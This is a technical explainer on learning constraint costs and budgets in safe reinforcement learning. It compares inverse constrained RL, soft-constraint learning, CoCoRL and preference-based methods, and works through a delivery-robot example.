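Behaviour alone can't determine both the cost function and the budget. For any positive number k, the limits J_C(π) ≤ d and k · J_C(π) ≤ k · d allow the same policies. A courier who accepts up to 2 contacts per trip acts the same whether each contact has a cost of 1 and the budget is 2, or each has a cost of 10 and the budget is 20. If all episodes have the same length, a designer can also add a constant to the cost of every step and raise the budget to match. Li and colleagues use this freedom to fix the learned budget at 0.

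Once the designers have fixed the cost function, they can look for a definite value for the budget. Suppose a person steers the delivery robot while the designers count contacts. The conclusions they can draw about the budget depend on what else they know about that person. The table assumes that the person values the routes exactly as the reward function does.

| Behaviour | What the designers know | What follows about the budget |
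|---|---|---|
| Fast on one trip in three, average cost 2 | The person is within the limit | At least 2 |
| The same | The person also earns at least 90% of the best reward allowed | Between 2 and 2.6 |
| The same | The person is optimal | Exactly 2 |
| Always fast, average cost 4 | The person is optimal | At least 4 |
| Always slow, average cost 1 | The person is optimal | Exactly 1 |

The second row comes from the best-reward curve. The person earns 7.33, so V*(d) can be at most 7.33/0.9 = 8.15, which the curve reaches at a budget of 2.6. In the fourth row, the limit does not affect the person's choice, so their behaviour does not show how much higher the limit might be.

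The last row also assumes that the person would mix routes if that earned more. A courier who prefers to stick to one route would take the slow one under any budget from 1 to just below 4.

We also can't tell from behaviour what kind of limit the person follows. One fast trip in three fits a limit of 2 contacts per trip on average, but it also fits a rule of at most 2 contacts on two-thirds of trips. With only ten recorded trips, an average of 2 also has a margin of error of about 0.9.

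### Why a learned reward can't replace the limit

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that makes observed behaviour optimal. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that a reward learned from careful demonstrators can fail to capture their caution, so it cannot always replace a budget.

The reason is the tie between routes described earlier. Any reward function that makes it optimal to go fast on one trip in three also makes it optimal to go fast on every trip, so a robot trained on it could make 4 contacts per trip.

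They also prove that sometimes no single penalty can explain two demonstrators who share a limit. Suppose a second courier values every delivery twice as much, so the fast route is worth 20 and the slow route 12. With a budget of 2, both couriers take the fast route on one trip in three. For the routes to tie, the penalty on the fast route must exceed the penalty on the slow one by 4 for the first courier and by 8 for the second. No single penalty does both, but a budget of 2 explains both couriers.

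### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) learn a cost function from demonstrations when the reward is known. In their opening example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the shorter route, but the simulator doesn't include it. The expert takes the longer route even though it earns less reward, which is evidence that something is wrong with the shorter one.

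They assume that a demonstrator chooses a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, with probability proportional to exp(β · r(τ)) if it breaks no constraint, and never chooses it otherwise. Here r(τ) is the total reward and β measures how closely the demonstrator maximises it. A neural network ζ(s, a) outputs a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for permitted actions, and the cost is 1 − ζ. Training alternates between two steps:

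1. Train a policy that maximises reward within the current limit.
2. Raise ζ where the demonstrators go and lower it where only the trained policy goes.

An extra term encourages the network to forbid as little as possible.

The method assumes a budget of zero. This makes sense for a lion but not for the delivery robot, because the demonstrator with a budget of 2 sometimes takes the fast route. The exact version of the method would therefore have to classify the route as permitted, and the trained robot would take it on every trip.

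Anwar and colleagues tested inverse constrained RL on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which can move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint was a ban on going more than 3 units behind the origin. Their agents matched the experts' reward, as did agents trained with a variant of imitation learning. But when the researchers reused the cost learned from Ant on a simple point robot and on an Ant with two disabled legs, only inverse constrained RL still led to expert-level reward. With the two other methods tested, the robots broke no constraints, but the learned costs were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than those trained without a constraint.

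### Soft constraints and the choice of threshold

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, extend the idea to limits on the average. They too take the reward as known, because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or both. A person chooses the budget, which they call β, and the algorithm learns a cost function to go with it in two alternating steps:

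1. Find the policy with the highest reward within the current limit and add it to a list.
2. Change the cost function to make the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost at or below β.

If there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's, the exact procedure recovers the expert's behaviour. The practical version replaces the list with a weighted mixture of policies and does not have this guarantee.

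Gaurav and colleagues argue that the budget β can be fixed in advance without loss if the cost function can take any value, because the costs can then scale to match. But their network can only produce costs between 0 and 1 per step, so it can't always scale them up enough. When they compared β values of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 in two small grid worlds, higher values led to more cells with high costs and to cost functions further from the true one.

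The same thing happens with the delivery robot if each trip counts as one step and the demonstrator goes fast on one trip in three. The last column shows the result if the robot's estimate of its average cost is 0.005 too low.

| β | Learned cost, fast | Learned cost, slow | Fast trips allowed | Fast trips with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 33% | 34% |
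| 0.99 | 1 | 0.985 | 33% | 67% |

All three limits reproduce the demonstrator exactly. At 0.99, however, the two routes have almost the same cost, so a tiny error doubles the number of fast trips. β is therefore a technical setting that affects accuracy, and it can't be interpreted as an amount of tolerated harm.

On all six simulated tasks, Gaurav and colleagues' method learned cost functions closer to the true ones than inverse constrained RL did. On one grid world, its mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 for inverse constrained RL. They also learned a cost function from about 100 recorded drives on German motorways. It implied that a car travelling at 20 metres per second should stay 60 to 80 metres behind the next one, measured between their centres, and that a car at 40 metres per second should stay 125 to 150 metres behind. Nobody knows the true cost function for motorway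 driving, but a road-safety engineer could at least check whether those distances are sensible.

### Budgets from experts' average cost

Sometimes the cost is easy to measure, but the reward and the budget are unknown. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric vehicle whose sensors record battery level and temperature, but nobody has specified the safe ranges. They use the experts' average cost as the budget.

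The reward comes from a second network trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the experts'. The agent receives a higher reward when this network misclassifies its actions as an expert's.

For each task, the demonstrations were ten trajectories from expert agents trained with constrained RL. The resulting budgets were 51.1 for Point Goal, 93.5 for Point Button and 196.6 for Car Button, far above the customary limit of 25. These budgets also depend on the limits the expert agents had in training. In the *OmniSafe* results described earlier, an agent with no cost limit averaged about 46 on a closely related version of Point Goal, so a budget set at the expert average of 51.1 may hardly restrict the agent.

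A budget estimated from ten trajectories is also imprecise. On Car Button, the reported spread in the experts' cost is 25.4. If that is the standard deviation between trajectories, the average cost has a standard error of about 8.

On Point Goal, the best of their three methods earned 95% of the experts' reward and stayed within the experts' average cost. GAIL, a standard imitation method that ignores cost, earned about the same reward but exceeded that average cost by 7.3. On Car Button, a harder task, the method that did best on Point Goal exceeded the experts' average cost by 13.3. Only one of the three methods stayed within it, and that method earned 42% of the experts' reward.

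As with parity with human performance, the resulting budget may be far above what the robot could achieve.

### Safe sets from demonstrators with different goals

Lindner and colleagues learn limits from demonstrators whose rewards are unknown and may differ, but who share the same limits, as drivers going to different places share the same traffic rules. They describe each demonstrator by the averages of several features, such as speed or closeness to other cars, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If the demonstrators all stay within the limits, any mixture of their policies does too. A policy is therefore safe if its feature averages fall inside the convex hull of the demonstrators' averages, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them.

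Their algorithm, CoCoRL, derives both the cost functions and their thresholds from the sides of this shape. A standard constrained RL algorithm can then maximise a new reward inside the shape. Lindner and colleagues prove that the shape is the largest set anyone can assume to be safe without further information.

The shape can also rule out obviously safe behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrators all go fast on between 10% and 33% of trips. The upper end correctly limits the average cost to 2, but the lower end forces the robot to go fast on at least 10% of trips, even though always going slow would cause the fewest contacts. The designers can fix this by adding a demonstration they know to be safe, in this case one that always takes the slow route.

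In grid worlds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL saw demonstrations of only left and right turns at a junction, then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then faced aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. All of these demonstrations were synthetic.

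### Comparisons and safety labels

People can also judge recordings of an agent instead of doing the task themselves. Preference methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which links choices between two trajectories to their learned costs, written Ĉ:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1/(1 + exp(Ĉ(τ₁) − Ĉ(τ₂))).

Comparisons between trajectories depend only on the difference in cost, so they can't show where acceptable behaviour ends. Li and colleagues add a label that marks each trajectory as safe or unsafe, and treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. Safe trajectories should then have a learned cost of at most 0, and unsafe ones a cost above 0. The agent has to keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

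A label shows which side of the limit a trajectory is on, but not how far it is from the limit. With a true budget of 2, people would label the robot's slow trips safe and its fast trips unsafe. If the algorithm learns a cost of −1 for slow trips and +1 for fast ones, the robot could go fast on half its trips with an average learned cost of 0, but its true average would be 2.5 contacts, above the budget. The correct learned costs would be −1 and +2.

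Li and colleagues find the same bias in simulated robots. One collision often leads to several more, so a few episodes have very high costs. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns a more symmetric cost distribution and underestimates the average cost. To correct this, they add a "dead zone" by training the model to give unsafe trajectories a cost above a positive number δ instead of just above 0.

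In the robot example, a dead zone of 1 could raise the fast route's learned cost from 1 to the correct value of 2, but only by luck. People would apply the same labels if the fast route caused 10 contacts, although the robot should then go fast on only one trip in nine. Li and colleagues prove that a dead zone raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but they don't prove that it raises the cost to the right level.

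The experiments used 20,000 answers computed from the true cost and budget instead of answers from people, with 18,000 used before policy training and 2,000 during it. The table compares the method with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with RLSF, an earlier method that learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step and needs the true budget as an input.

| Task and true budget | Li and colleagues: reward | Cost | Bradley–Terry: reward | Cost | RLSF: reward | Cost |
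|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 3.2 | 34.9 | 4.1 | 41.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 8.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 | 50.8 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

Li and colleagues' method stayed just under the hidden budget on all three tasks and on two simulated driving tasks. On Button, the ordinary model classified 82% of trajectories correctly, compared with 80% for Li and colleagues' model, but the agent trained with it exceeded the budget by 27%. Classifying trajectories accurately as safe or unsafe therefore doesn't ensure that the agent's average cost stays within the budget.

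The size of the dead zone greatly affected the agent's true cost on Goal, which was 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with a dead zone of 1 and 16.5 with a dead zone of 2. A team would have to measure the true cost to tell that 1 is the best of these, and if it could do that, it might not need the labels. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts δ to match the predicted share of unsafe trajectories to the labelled share. This helps correct how many trajectories count as unsafe, but gives no direct information about how bad they are.

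The labels collected during policy training were also important. Without them, the agent's cost on Goal was 22.7, which is over the budget.

### What a person still has to supply

| Method | Input | Learned | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Demonstrations and the reward | Cost function | A budget close to zero |
| Gaurav and colleagues | Demonstrations and the reward | Cost function | The threshold β |
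| Shao and colleagues | Demonstrations and the cost function | Budget | The choice of experts |
| Lindner and colleagues | Demonstrations with unknown rewards | Cost functions and thresholds | The features, and assurance that every demonstrator is safe |
| RLSF | Feedback on parts of trajectories | Cost function | The budget |
| Li and colleagues | Comparisons and safety labels | Cost function and budget together | What "safe" means, and the starting dead zone |

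All of these methods still require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. When the budget is an average over experts, for instance, whoever chooses the experts makes that decision. An operator that records only its fastest couriers gets a higher budget without having to propose one.

### Demonstrators who break the rules

The effect of a careless demonstrator varies greatly between methods. Suppose 49 couriers always take the slow route because the limit requires it, and one ignores the limit and always takes the fast route. The table shows the highest average cost each exact method would then allow.

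| Method | Average contacts per trip |
|---|---|
| Expert average | 1.06 |
| Soft constraints, with all demonstrations pooled | 1.06 |
| Inverse constrained RL with a zero budget | 4 |
| Safe set | 4 |

One bad courier barely changes the average but removes the limit under the last two methods. The neural version of inverse constrained RL is less sensitive to such outliers, because its network can still assign some cost to a route that demonstrators rarely take. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that assuming safe demonstrations is a main limitation. Before using a safe set, the designers should look at the demonstrators at its edges, since they determine how much the robot is allowed to do.

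Demonstrators can also be more cautious than the limit requires. If every courier takes the slow route out of habit, a method that assumes they are maximising reward will learn that the fast route is forbidden, and a robot that obeys this constraint would be safe but needlessly slow. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would find other constraints that make the demonstrations look optimal.

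Occasional random slips in the demonstrators' moves can make the learned cost function more accurate. In a grid world tested by Gaurav and colleagues, the error in the cost function was 0.08 when moves always worked and 0.02 when 10% of them went astray. The slips led the demonstrators to visit more of the grid, which gave the algorithm more to learn from. When 50% of moves went astray, the error was 0.08 again.

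### People who disagree

Li and colleagues tested their method with some answers deliberately wrong. They measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where lower is better. On Goal, the distance rose from 16.8 with clean answers to 36.8 with 10% noise and 82.8 with 30%, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 79.6. They don't report whether the resulting agents met the budget.

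Noise of this kind is a poor model of disagreement, because people who disagree about risk do so consistently. Suppose 60% of staff label the robot's fast trips unsafe and 40% label them safe, while 95% label its slow trips safe. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives the two kinds of trip costs of

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.

The robot can then go fast on 88% of its trips before its average learned cost rises above 0. At that rate it would make 3.6 contacts per trip, even though most staff consider a fast trip unsafe. If 95% of staff had called fast trips unsafe, the limit would be 50%. The learned cost doesn't distinguish divided opinion about a serious event from agreement about a mild one. A dead zone of 1 lowers the limit only from 88% to about 74%.

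Designers should therefore look at each group's labels separately before pooling them, because a single model trained on all the labels would hide differences between the groups. If the receptionist calls fast trips unsafe and the people waiting for parcels call them safe, the difference probably reflects who bears the risk.

### Dislike and danger

People may also prefer one recording to another for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the robot beeps as it passes the staff's desks on the slow route, while the fast route runs behind a partition. Staff may prefer the fast route because of the beeping, and the algorithm will then learn a lower cost for it even though it has four times as many contacts.

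Li and colleagues' examples of unsafe driving include collisions and uncomfortable manoeuvres. Although both may deserve a limit, the limits should differ because a passenger can decide how much discomfort to accept, but not how much risk a pedestrian should bear.

It helps to ask annotators about reward and cost separately, as Safe RLHF does with helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned cost can also be compared with something measurable, such as the number of contacts on a trip. If trips with more contacts don't tend to have higher learned costs, the annotators' answers are probably about something else.

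### Learned limits that no policy can meet

A learned limit can be infeasible even when the people who supplied the data easily met their own. In inverse constrained RL, an action has zero cost only if the network outputs exactly 1, which it never does. Every permitted action therefore has a small cost, and a budget of zero is impossible to meet. Anwar and colleagues use a very small positive budget instead, but even that can be too strict in long episodes, because a cost of 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1.

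The rule that turns demonstrations into a budget can also make the constraint infeasible. Shao and colleagues compared their methods with an earlier one, LGAIL, which needs a limit below the experts' lowest cost in any episode. They set the limit at 90% of that cost. For the delivery robot, the lowest cost on any trip is 1, so this rule would set a budget of 0.9, which no policy can meet.

RLSF seems to have run into a similar problem in Li and colleagues' experiments. At the end of training, the average learned cost was about 90 on Goal, against a budget of 20, and about 78 on Button, against a budget of 40. The agents' true costs were only 8.2 and 4.3. RLSF was still training the agents to reduce a cost that it had greatly overestimated, which explains the poor rewards. These figures are consistent with an impossible budget, though they don't prove that no policy could meet the learned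 limit.

A safe set always contains the demonstrators' own policies, so it can't be empty in the environment where they acted. It may become unreachable if traffic or the building changes. In the driving simulation, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the set, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the optimiser's reliance on random exploration. When this happened, the car fell back on a controller that stopped before the junction and received no reward.

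Designers can test whether the limit is feasible as before, by training an agent to minimise the learned cost alone. If the limit is impossible to meet, they should first check whether the learned cost function is wrong. If they still need to loosen the limit, they should express the change as a number of contacts or another real quantity, because the units of a learned cost are arbitrary.

### Asking for the budget directly

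None of these algorithms involves asking people how much harm they would accept. If the cost function is known, only the budget is unknown, and a designer can find it with far fewer than 20,000 questions.

For the delivery robot, the designer could describe a typical month with an average of 2.5 contacts per trip, including how many deliveries the robot could make at that level, and ask a member of staff whether that is acceptable. If not, the designer would ask about 1.75 next, and if so, about 3.25. Five questions reduce the initial range of 1 to 4 to a width of less than 0.1. The designer could repeat the questions after six months, when staff have seen the robot at work.

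This also shows the group where its members disagree. If five people give limits of 1.5, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the average of 2.5 is too high for three of them. The group can then discuss whose limit should count, perhaps giving more weight to the people the robot is most likely to hit.

Direct questions work less well for rare, serious harm. Few people can reliably sense the difference between 2 and 20 injuries per million trips, and their answers may depend on the wording. Demonstrations don't help either, because a courier could make thousands of trips without an injury under either limit. For such harms, it is better to start from a tolerated yearly risk, as described earlier.
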